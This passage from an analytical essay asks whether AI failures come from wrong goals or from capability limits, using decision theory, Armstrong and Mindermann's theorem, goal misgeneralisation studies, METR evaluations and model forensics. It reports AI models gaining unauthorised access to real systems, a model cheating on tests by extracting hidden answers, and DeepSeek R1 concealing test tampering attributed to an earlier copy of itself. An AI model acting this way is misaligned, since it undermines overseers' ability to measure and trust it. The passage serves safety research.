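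A wrong objective can also be harmless. If an agent counted the loss of an only copy as 1,000 instead of 100, it would have the wrong values, but they would make it ask the owner's permission too often. Henry Sidgwick, another classical utilitarian, made the same point about people. He argued that if there is more general happiness when people often act from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives. Julia Driver similarly defends the view that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good effects. In her account, some virtues even depend on ignorance. Her best-known example is modesty, which she says involves underrating oneself.

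One objection to global consequentialism is that it is inconsistent. The best character for a person to have will sometimes lead them to do something other than the best act, so the theory seems to imply both that they should have that character and that they should not act as it leads them to. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends a version of the theory against this objection. *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* (2020) objects to extending consequentialism beyond acts, and finds claims about other things most plausible when they are really claims about reasons for action. Chappell (2024), in *Consequentialism*, accepts that one can be a consequentialist about action but denies that the only question about a motive is whether it promotes value.

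These objections do little to weaken the case when it is applied to AI safety. They mostly concern what matters about people's characters besides their effects, such as what we have reason to feel about them. Developers have to choose which objective to train into a system and whether to remove an existing one, and all these critics can accept that effects count when choosing between actions.

More importantly, global consequentialism does not justify ignoring goals. Bentham and his successors wanted to know people's motives because motives have effects. The same reasoning applies to a mesa-objective, which may affect outcomes more than any other fact about a system, even if nobody thinks it matters for its own sake.

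### Losses first

System safety is a branch of engineering that was developed for missiles, aircraft and chemical plants. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions in its surroundings, leads to a loss. Her method starts with the losses people won't accept, then works backwards to the hazards and the constraints that would prevent them. She stresses that many accidents happen even though every component met its specification, so a search for the broken part may find nothing.

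For the file-deleting agents, the loss is somebody's only copy of their work, and the hazard is that the agent can permanently delete a folder without approval. One constraint, that every deletion goes to a recycle bin first, protects the owner from all three faulty agents and from the sound agent when its guess turns out badly, so the engineer who adds the bin doesn't need to know which agent is running.

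But Leveson also gives every controller in a system, human or automatic, a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls. Analysts who use her method ask how that picture could become wrong and how the controller could act badly even if the picture is correct. This is very close to the distinction between false beliefs and other faults. Analysts apply it only after they have settled which losses count, and they use it to help find constraints.

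The best-known case of a false belief that might have led to catastrophe is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. The satellite system for detecting American missile launches reported one launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, partly because he thought an American first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and because ground radars showed none. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

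The warning system had no objective of its own. The Soviet Union wanted it to detect real launches, and it failed by reporting launches that had not happened. Langosco and colleagues wrote that capability failures risk only "accidents due to incompetence". In a sense this was one, but it could have led to nuclear war. Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine. The danger came less from the size of the error than from the weapons the leadership controlled, and an AI system with a wrong goal would also need something powerful to act through.

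In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that debates about AI policy tend to assume that the systems work, when many deployed systems don't. Some were given impossible tasks, others had engineering faults, and vendors exaggerated what their products could do. Anyone who looks only for wrong goals will miss these problems. But the paper's argument concerns products already on the market, and it doesn't show how much harm each kind of failure would do in far more capable systems.

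Legislators also tend to define accidents by their results. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not depend on whether the system had a wrong goal.

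A definition like this, though, counts only actual losses, so it would exclude the false alarm of 1983, which is the outcome view's best example. People who record accidents often handle the difference between actual and expected outcomes by keeping a separate category for near misses and dangers that have not yet done harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies events in its AI incident monitor by whether harm occurred. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers events between April and July 2026, when models made by the AI company Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests with misconfigured environments. A machine-written note, which the OECD says does not represent its members' official views, attributes the breaches to a "malfunction"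 and classes them as an incident instead of a hazard because the harm was real. The label would be the same whether the models had mistaken the real systems for simulated ones or had known they were real and carried on. It is enough for counting incidents, but it gives Anthropic very little help in deciding what to change.

Civil law has a similar division of labour between courts and companies. Under strict liability, which in many countries applies to defective products and to dangerous activities such as blasting, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. The company pays for the harm it caused, and the court doesn't need to investigate its state of mind. But the company still has a strong reason to find out why the harm occurred, because it will have to pay again if the harm recurs.

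### What a diagnosis is worth

The main reply to the outcome view is itself consequentialist. After an accident, somebody has to choose what to do, usually without knowing the cause, and information about the cause is valuable if it could change that choice. In Jill's case, using the Encyclopedia's figures, a perfect test to tell the cure from the poison would raise her expected value from 90 to 100, so the test would be worth up to 10. If drug A were also a complete cure, the test would be worth nothing, because she would prescribe A whatever the result.

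Suppose an AI agent has an accident, and its developers think there is a 0.2 chance that it has a wrong goal and a 0.8 chance that it only made a mistake. They must either patch the agent, which costs 1 but fixes only mistakes, or retrain it, which costs 30 and fixes both. A wrong goal left unfixed will cost 100 later.

Without a diagnosis, retraining costs 30 and the patch has an expected cost of

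$$1 + 0.2 \times 100 = 21$$

so the developers should use the patch and accept the risk. A perfect diagnosis would let them patch the mistakes and keep retraining for the wrong goals:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 30 = 6.8$$

It saves 14.2, and the developers should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

Suppose the developers have only an imperfect test, which flags 70% of wrong goals and wrongly flags 10% of mistakes. Out of 100 accidents like this one, 20 come from wrong goals and 80 from mistakes. The test flags 14 of the wrong goals and 8 of the mistakes, so the developers retrain 22 agents and patch the other 78, including 6 with wrong goals.

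$$\frac{22 \times 30 + 78 \times 1 + 6 \times 100}{100} \approx 13.4$$

Even this mediocre test saves about 7.6 per accident, more than half of what a perfect diagnosis would save.

The result is sensitive to the cost of an uncured wrong goal. The table keeps all the other figures the same.

| Cost of an uncured wrong goal | Best choice without diagnosis | Expected cost without diagnosis | With perfect diagnosis | With the imperfect test |
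|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | patch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | patch | 21 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| 1,000 | retrain | 30 | 6.8 | 30 |

In the top row, diagnosis is worth nothing because patching would be the better choice even if the developers knew for certain that the agent had a wrong goal. Applying the patch and living with the consequences would cost 11 in total, while retraining would cost 30.

In the bottom row, the stakes are ten times higher than in the middle row. A perfect diagnosis is worth more (23.2), but the imperfect test is now useless. An agent it doesn't flag still has a 6 in 78 chance (about 7.7%) of having a wrong goal. If a wrong goal leads to a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is about 77, so the developers would retrain the agent anyway.

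Let $p$ be the developers' probability of a wrong goal once they have seen the test result, and $L$ the cost of leaving it uncured. Retraining is worth its extra cost when

$$p \times L > 30 - 1 = 29$$

A test is useful only if one of its results would put $p \times L$ above 29 and another would put it below. Here $p$ is about 0.64 after a flag and 0.077 without one, so the test is useful only when $L$ is between about 46 and 377. A test that missed fewer wrong goals would stay useful at higher stakes. Diagnosis matters more as the stakes rise only if it is good enough, and a system with a wrong goal may have a reason to hide it.

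The value of a diagnosis depends on the available remedies as well as the stakes. Suppose the cost is again 100, but the developers can also use a safeguard that costs 5 and prevents further harm from either cause. (The recycle bin might be one.) Without a diagnosis, they would choose the safeguard. With a perfect diagnosis, they would use the patch for mistakes and the safeguard for wrong goals, at an expected cost of 1.8. The most they should pay for the diagnosis therefore falls from 14.2 to 3.2. The imperfect test is worth nothing, because patching an unflagged agent would still leave an expected cost of 8.7, so the developers would use the safeguard whatever the result. If the safeguard cost no more than the patch, even a perfect diagnosis would be worth nothing.

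These sums leave out some benefits of a diagnosis. If the agent did have a wrong goal, its developers would probably want to check any other systems they had trained in the same way before building the next one. They also need a starting estimate of how common wrong goals are. If the chance of a wrong goal were 0.5 instead of 0.2, and an uncured one still counted as a loss of 100, they would retrain every agent unless a diagnosis cleared it. The benefit of the diagnosis would then be avoiding needless retraining instead of catching wrong goals they would otherwise miss.

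### What intentions predict

Scanlon's view of intention includes the same reply without the mathematics. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) grants that an agent's intention can sometimes affect whether an act is permissible. Lillehammer reports that one way it can do so is through what Scanlon calls predictive significance. If I break a promise to you because I want to harm you, my intention may affect what the breach leads to, and you have reason to worry about what I will do next.

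*Intention and impermissibility* illustrates this with two ways of bombing a target. A general about to launch a missile has no need to examine her motives first, or to find someone with better motives to launch it, because the missile will do the same damage whoever launches it. If she sends pilots instead, circumstances may change before they arrive, and they may have to choose between the greatest military effect and the greatest number of dead civilians. Their choice may depend on what they thought the mission was for, so the general has a consequentialist reason to send pilots with the right intentions.

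Mill made much the same allowance in his reply to Davies, writing that a motive matters to our estimate of a person, especially if it indicates a habitual disposition from which useful or hurtful actions are likely to arise. This allowance also gives a reason to treat the two generals differently, whether or not B's order was worse than A's. As *Reconsidering Double Effect* points out, a general who loses his command also loses future opportunities to kill civilians, and General B would look for such opportunities.

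An AI agent that always performs the same action is like the missile. If developers have tested that action and know its effects, they gain little by asking what objective lies behind it. An agent that plans its own steps for days at a time is much more like the pilots, because it will face choices that nobody examined beforehand. Its objective is then part of the evidence about what it will cause, so someone who cares only about outcomes should want to know it.

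None of this makes a wrong goal worse than a false belief that would cause the same harm. A pilot with good intentions and an old map may bomb a hospital that opened after the map was printed, and may do so again on every flight until he gets a new map. His general needs to ask about his map as well as his intentions, unless the army has grounded all its planes, in which case she doesn't need to ask about either.

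## The case that no clear line can be drawn

The general who worries about her pilot can ask him about his intentions and check his map, but a developer with a misbehaving network usually starts with only a record of what it did. Some researchers doubt that such a record, however long, can show whether the network's goal or its understanding was at fault. Others doubt that a network always has a goal distinct from its understanding.

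### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved the best-known result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They were thinking of people. One proposal for making AI safe is to have a machine watch people, infer what they want and help them get it. But people make mistakes, often in regular ways, so the machine has to infer from their behaviour both what they want and how their biases, short-sighted planning and false beliefs turn those wants into actions. The mathematics doesn't require the observed agent to be human, so the result applies equally to developers watching a learned optimiser.

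A policy $\pi$ gives one action for every situation. A reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains everything that lies between wanting and doing, so a false belief belongs in the planner, along with poor foresight and careless search. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the policy if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

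In these terms, a goal failure is a fault in $R$ and a capability failure is a fault in $p$.

In the theorem, the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. Yet for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

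Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities about an agent's goal. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, so that ambiguity is harmless. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level may be trying to reach the wall or may just be moving right, and Langosco and colleagues settled which by building a wall it could run through. But their inference assumes that the agent is reasonably good at achieving its goal. If that is also in doubt, new levels can't reveal the goal, because for any reward function, some planner would produce whatever the agent does in those levels.

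Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a machine that has to act on its guess about the reward function could do badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its input is an implausible hypothesis, and scientists usually reject implausible hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make this preference exact by measuring a thing's complexity $K$ as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then consider three planner-reward pairs that are compatible with any policy but that nobody would accept as an explanation.

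| Pair | How it works | As an account of an agent that deletes a folder |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\, 0)$ | The reward is always zero, and the planner returns $\pi$ regardless | It wants nothing and deletes from fixed habit |
| $(p_g,\, R_\pi)$ | $R_\pi$ pays 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else; the greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward | It is perfectly rational, and deleting this folder now is exactly what it wants |
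| $(-p_g,\, -R_\pi)$ | The reward has its sign reversed, and the planner picks the lowest score | It hates deleting folders and always does what it hates most |

Take any compatible pair, the true one included. A program that outputs the pair needs only a short extra instruction, "run the planner on the reward", to output the policy. Given the policy, a few more lines build any of the three pairs in the table. So, for every compatible $(p, R)$,

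$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the additions, and the other two pairs obey the same inequality. Since this holds for the simplest compatible pair as well, the silly explanations are within $c$ of the simplest explanation there is.

Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same length. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as its opposite. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, because the two reversals cancel. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from the opposite.

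The size of $c$ depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true pair could have a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which a few basic operations are short, as in ordinary languages. They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the silly ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the silly pairs.

They base the conjecture mostly on facts about people. A full account of one person's biases has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price that person will pay, and why the shift seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A learned optimiser might be much simpler. If a network consisted of a short search procedure and a short objective, that pair would be among the simplest explanations of the network's behaviour, but so would its reversed twin and the three pairs in the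 table.

People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions did not come from observation. They call them normative assumptions.

Machine-learning researchers often assume noisy rationality, meaning that an agent makes random errors but takes better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption fails when errors are systematic, because a recurring error then looks like a preference. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that a CoinRun agent that keeps running past coins does not care about them. If the agent has no concept of a coin, as Trinh and colleagues suggested after examining the internals of similar agents, that conclusion is at best misleading.

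The theorem leaves open whether there is a true division between goal and planner. It concerns an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Developers also know how they trained the network and can examine its internal activity, but they will still need assumptions to decide which parts of that activity count as goals.

### Beliefs and values in a single product

Economists have met a version of the problem in which both explanations are sensible, so neither can be dismissed as easily as an agent that hates everything it does.

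Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, consider people who value the same thing differently depending on what happens. Their examples include insurance on irreplaceable things, such as life, health and heirlooms. Someone who would have little use for money after losing an heirloom will buy little insurance, and an insurer can't distinguish that person from someone who thinks the loss is unlikely.

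The algebra is short. A "state" $s$ is one way the world might be, $p(s)$ is its probability, and $u(x, s)$ is the value of getting $x$ in that state. An option $f$ that yields $f(s)$ in state $s$ is worth

$$V(f) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(f(s), s)$$

Probability and value enter $V$ only as a product. Multiplying the probability of one state by 100 and dividing the value of everything in that state by 100 therefore leaves $V$ the same for every option. The probabilities then add up to more than 1, but dividing them all by their total reduces every option's $V$ by the same factor, so every choice stays the same.

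According to Karni and Schmeidler, Kenneth Arrow claimed in 1974 that no observations can uniquely separate tastes from beliefs with preferences like these. They add that this depends on how far one can reasonably restrict behaviour.

The agents in the file-deletion example fit the pattern exactly. Agent A puts the chance of no backup at 1 in 901 and scores the loss at −100, while Agent B puts the chance at 1 in 10 and scores the loss at −1. Multiplying A's 1/901 by 100 and dividing its −100 by 100 changes the loss to −1 and leaves 900/901 for a backup and 100/901 for no backup. Dividing these two values by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1, so A now has the same probabilities and loss score as B.

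### What separates the file-deleting agents

Suppose the backup software issues a warning that is $k$ times as likely if there is no backup as if there is one. The warning divides each agent's odds on a backup by $k$. A's odds fall from 900 to 1 to $900/k$ to 1, and since it counts the loss as 100 times the gain, it goes on deleting as long as

$$\frac{900}{k} > 100$$

B's odds fall from 9 to 1 to $9/k$ to 1, and it counts loss and gain equally, so it goes on deleting as long as

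$$\frac{9}{k} > 1$$

Both conditions simplify to $k < 9$, so any evidence about the backup that stops one agent also stops the other and can't be used to tell them apart.

This limits how well we can tell them apart by correcting A's belief and seeing whether it starts asking the owner. Moving A's belief to the true chance, 1 in 10, takes evidence with a strength of 100, and the same evidence would make B stop deleting too.

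Agent C, which does not count losing the only copy as a loss, is easier to identify. If we tell all three agents, with good evidence, that no backup exists, A and B ask the owner and C deletes. The test works only if the agents believe the message. An agent with the right values that gave "no backup" a probability of exactly zero would also go on deleting, because no finite amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Karni and Schmeidler mention a similar ambiguity. A person may be indifferent between options that differ in only one state because he thinks that state is impossible, or because he doesn't care which prize he gets in it.

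An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* can be read as a failure of either goal or capabilities. In training, the agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner, although it received penalties and could observe them. They describe its goal as following its partner. But an agent whose goal was to visit the spheres in the right order would take the same path if it had an unshakeable belief that its partner knew that order.

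Separating A from B requires varying more than the evidence about the backup. Another agent, D, illustrates how much each test depends on assumptions. D has B's beliefs, but it gives everything that happens in a world without a backup one hundredth of the weight that A would, including any points it wins or loses there.

| Test | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of 5 to 1 for "no backup" | deletes | deletes | deletes |
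| Evidence of 20 to 1 for "no backup" | asks | asks | asks |
| "How likely is it that there is no backup?" | 1 in 901 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| "At what chance of no backup would you stop deleting?" | 1 in 101 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| A bet that wins 1 point if a backup exists and loses 50 if none does | accepts | declines | accepts |
| An offer to make a backup before deleting, at a cost of 0.15 | deletes at once | makes one | makes one |

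The easiest test is to ask the agent for the probability. This assumes that the agent can put a number on its belief, reports it honestly and uses the same number when it acts. An agent with B's values and a reason to hide them would answer "1 in 901".

The question about the stopping point is close to Karni and Schmeidler's own remedy. They imagine a football fan who hasn't heard the weather forecast but can already say that he will watch the game on television unless the chance of rain is below 10%. From enough answers like this, an observer can work out the fan's values without knowing what he believes about the weather, and then infer that belief from what he does.

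This works only if the imagined choices match the real ones. Karni and Schmeidler make it an axiom that when two options differ in only one state, the fan ranks them the same way under imagined probabilities as under his own. From this and the usual axioms, they prove that his probabilities are unique, provided that in every state he prefers some outcomes to others. They admit that some of the comparisons are hard to picture as real choices, such as one between sitting in the stadium in the rain and sitting at home while the sun shines.

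The probabilities inferred from a person's choices also depend on the axioms used. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) links a person's actual preferences to those they would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* later pointed out that this set is arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system does guarantee one, but its probabilities may differ from those given by the classic method even when values don't depend on the state.

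The bet separates A from B because A is willing to stake a great deal on the backup:

$$\frac{900}{901} - \frac{50}{901} \approx 0.94 \qquad\text{against}\qquad 0.9 - 0.1 \times 50 = -4.1$$

It assumes that a point is worth the same whether or not a backup exists. For D, a point's worth depends on whether there is a backup, so D values the bet at 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and accepts, although it has the same beliefs as B. Most people would reasonably dismiss D as too strange to worry about, but doing so makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

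The offer to make a backup is different because it changes the state. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. His choice alters his chance of surviving, so it reveals more than a choice between options with fixed probabilities would.

Deleting at once is worth about 0.89 to A and 0.8 to B and D, and deleting with a sure backup is worth 1 to all of them. A would therefore give up as much as 0.11 to secure the backup, and B and D as much as 0.2. B and D are more careful even though they care less about the file, because they think a backup is more likely to be missing. The test assumes that the agent's values depend on whether a backup exists when it deletes the folder. If D were instead indifferent in every world that started without a backup, it would delete at once, like A.

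### Attempts to define the line

Langosco and colleagues' definition rests on the comparison between agents and goalless "devices" that they tried out in their grid. For a recorded path $\tau$, with $R$ for a possible reward and $d$ for a possible device, the two probabilities are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

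The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

This test can misclassify agent A. A opens the log, finds the folder and deletes it, which looks purposeful, and the designers' score is low. If the list of possible rewards includes one for an empty disk, the test classes A as a goal failure, like B. This happens because a popular choice for $p(\tau \mid R)$ makes a path's probability rise exponentially with its reward. That choice again assumes noisy rationality, so it cannot represent an agent that plans well from a false belief.

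The grid experiment has the same gap, since an agent that wanted to reach the goal but hadn't noticed that the goal had moved would also have walked to the goal's old position. So the definition separates purposeful behaviour from flailing, but a false belief can produce either.

*Goal Misgeneralization* adds the requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation. Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning includes writing a better prompt or doing a little extra training. If the model could achieve the intended goal in this sense but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, the failure is goal misgeneralisation. They do not require the model to represent a goal internally, and they call their definition of capability provisional.

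By this standard, too, A's deletion is probably a goal failure. Adding the sentence "the backup log is a year old" might be enough to make A ask the owner, which would show that it is capable of the intended task, and its actual behaviour is consistent with the goal of clearing the disk. If A could not read dates and would need long training to learn, the same deletion would be a capability failure. The definition divides failures by how easily someone can repair them. That is useful, but it doesn't separate false beliefs from wrong values, and the definition's term "quickly" has no natural cut-off.

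An agent trained by Shah and colleagues shows why it is hard to separate failures of goal from failures of capability. The agent collects apples in a grid where monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. They trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present, and place the agent in the middle. But the agent could equally have had the right goal and kept expecting monsters, since its short training games had given it little reason to expect anything else.

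*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating a model after a worrying action, instead calls an action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system did harm without realising it. This definition finally classes A's failure as a mistake. But it classes B's deletion as misalignment only if B knows that the owner would object. If B had exactly the same values but had never learned how much people mind losing their files, the deletion would be a mistake. The definition therefore classifies failures by what the system knows about other people's wishes rather than by what it wants.

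Outside toy environments, it is often unclear how to apply any of these definitions. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, discusses an image classifier that learned to call tumours malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. The classifier may be good at the wrong task or bad at the right one, and its wrong diagnoses would be the same either way. Hadshar argues that in real settings a wrong goal often brings a capability failure with it. One researcher she interviewed said that when a language model produces falsehoods, it is partly a judgement call whether the model is exploiting a flawed objective or simply lacks the ability. Langosco and colleagues accept that the two are hard to disentangle in systems that learn from labelled examples, but they think the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, because there capability roughly corresponds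 to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to the reward function.

### Models without a single goal

All these definitions treat the system as one agent with one set of beliefs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that a language model is "split-brained". It might hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another, or one circuit might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The assistant that users talk to is also a character the underlying model produces, and the model may be responding to things the character doesn't know about. If such a model deletes a folder, there may be more than one correct answer to whether it believed there was a backup, or no correct answer.

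Even the small CoinRun network was divided in this way, since its moves and its estimates of future reward followed different proxies for the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its value estimates were entirely correct. They also concede that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their distinction between agents and devices.

In reply, the post uses "motive" in a weaker sense, to mean a simple, easily described factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a human wish. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks the user for each value before answering. On new sums with one or three unknowns,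 Gopher asked the right questions. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The factor "ask at least one question before answering" explains both the good behaviour and the absurd behaviour.

But the factor alone doesn't show whether the failure is one of goal or belief, because Gopher might be disposed to ask questions for their own sake or might have misread what the user wants. To decide, an investigator would have to find further factors, such as whether clearer instructions stop the questions. According to the post, when a model tries to look successful instead of succeeding, it may be impossible, or even meaningless, to say in a single run whether this is misalignment or lack of ability. The pattern over many runs can answer the question if the model does this more often when the task is harder, when oversight is weaker or when the model has something to gain.

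Some models may have no goal or set of capabilities that stays the same across contexts. Blaming such a model's failure on one or the other would not help predict what it will do. The model would also be unlikely to fail in the most feared way, which requires consistently pursuing one bad outcome, but it could still do a lot of damage in a single run.

Defining motives by what they predict also avoids part of the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their observer already knows the whole policy and wants to split it into parts, whereas an investigator has seen only some of a model's behaviour and wants to predict the rest. The three silly pairs are no use for this prediction, because writing them down requires already knowing what the agent does in every situation.

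The reversed twin can't be ruled out, since it makes exactly the same predictions as the sensible explanation. An investigator who only wants to forecast the agent's behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters when someone changes one part of the agent and leaves the other in place. For example, a better planner serves $R$ under one explanation and $-R$ under the other. Similarly, A and B respond identically to all evidence about the backup, but setting both their probabilities directly to 1 in 10 would stop A from deleting, while B would continue.

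## Whether investigators can tell the two failures apart

Investigators can't directly set a language model's estimate of the chance that a backup is missing to 1 in 10, so they have to rely on the model's test scores, what it writes before it acts, reruns with something changed and, if they have access to the network, readings of its internal activity. Test scores are the easiest to get, but they reveal very little about why a model failed.

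### What a score hides

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR calculated this for Sol using more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

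| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

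An invented example shows how the horizon can move so far. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is therefore below, at or well above 16 hours depending on how we score the cheating, even though its behaviour is the same.

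Each way of handling the cheating runs assumes something about what the model could have done without cheating. If we count cheating as failure, a model that could have solved the task but chose a shortcut gets the same score as one that could not, so a goal failure lowers the capability score. If we count it as success, we credit the model with solving a problem that it avoided. Discarding the runs is fair only if the model would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the rest, and it may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

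METR looked outside the test for help. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

The label "cheating" doesn't identify the cause either. METR applies it to what a model does, so a model that misread the rules gets the same label as one that ignored them. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Investigating models for misalignment* that capability evaluations test what models can do, while alignment evaluations have to determine whether they will misbehave. METR could not get a firm answer about Sol's capabilities without first deciding how to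 treat its misbehaviour.

Test designers can sometimes separate the two in advance. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues released in 2025, does this for false statements. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it takes to be true, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. They count the model as dishonest if it contradicts its earlier answer, and as inaccurate if the earlier answer was wrong. An agent that sincerely but wrongly reports a backup would score lower on accuracy but not on honesty. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Their method assumes that the neutral answer shows what the model believes. Asking an agent directly how likely it thinks a backup is has the same weakness.

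### How model forensics works

MASK tests models in situations that its designers prepared. When a model does something worrying that nobody planned for, investigators have to infer the cause from the action, which researchers have started to call model forensics. *Model Incrimination* describes a procedure in which investigators read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses about why it acted, then change the environment and see whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. Since nobody knows the true motive, they judge a hypothesis by whether independent experiments agree.

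Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz published case studies of this kind in 2026, with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda as advisers. In one, DeepSeek R1 took a maths test, and the testers asked it to report anything suspicious. It found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself. According to the note, the earlier copy had replaced the questions with easy ones so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 answered that it had seen nothing suspicious.

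Singh and Kroiz first checked whether R1 had misunderstood the question and thought it didn't cover the note. They changed the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood what the question covered.

R1 often wrote in its chain of thought that it was the same model that wrote the note and should act consistently with it, which suggested an unexpected motive for concealing the tampering. To test this, Singh and Kroiz attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer instead. R1's concealment rate fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models.

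Belief could still explain this result, because R1 might have found a note from itself more credible. If so, it should have expressed more doubt about the developer's note. It expressed doubt in 16.6% of runs with the developer's note and 12.2% with the original note, a difference Singh and Kroiz thought too small to explain the drop. They also interrupted R1 whenever it wrote a sentence about the earlier copy and made it write something else. Concealment fell to 33.0%, so these sentences influenced its decision. The credibility check is the weaker of the two tests because it assumes that R1 writes down its doubts.

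A counterfactual test can mislead investigators if the change they make is flawed. Singh and Kroiz say that they rarely got a change right on the first attempt, because the model would interpret it differently from how they meant it or react to a side effect. Even a change without these problems can mislead if a model has several motives.

Singh and Kroiz found this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in a task where the model had to improve a company's funding email to investors. In the company's files, the model discovered that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. It raised concerns about this in the email in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when Singh and Kroiz removed the ethically troubling content, and to about 3% only when they removed several possible reasons for raising concerns at once.

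Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden alone lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%. With several stronger reasons removed, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who had run only the first test would have concluded that the country didn't matter.

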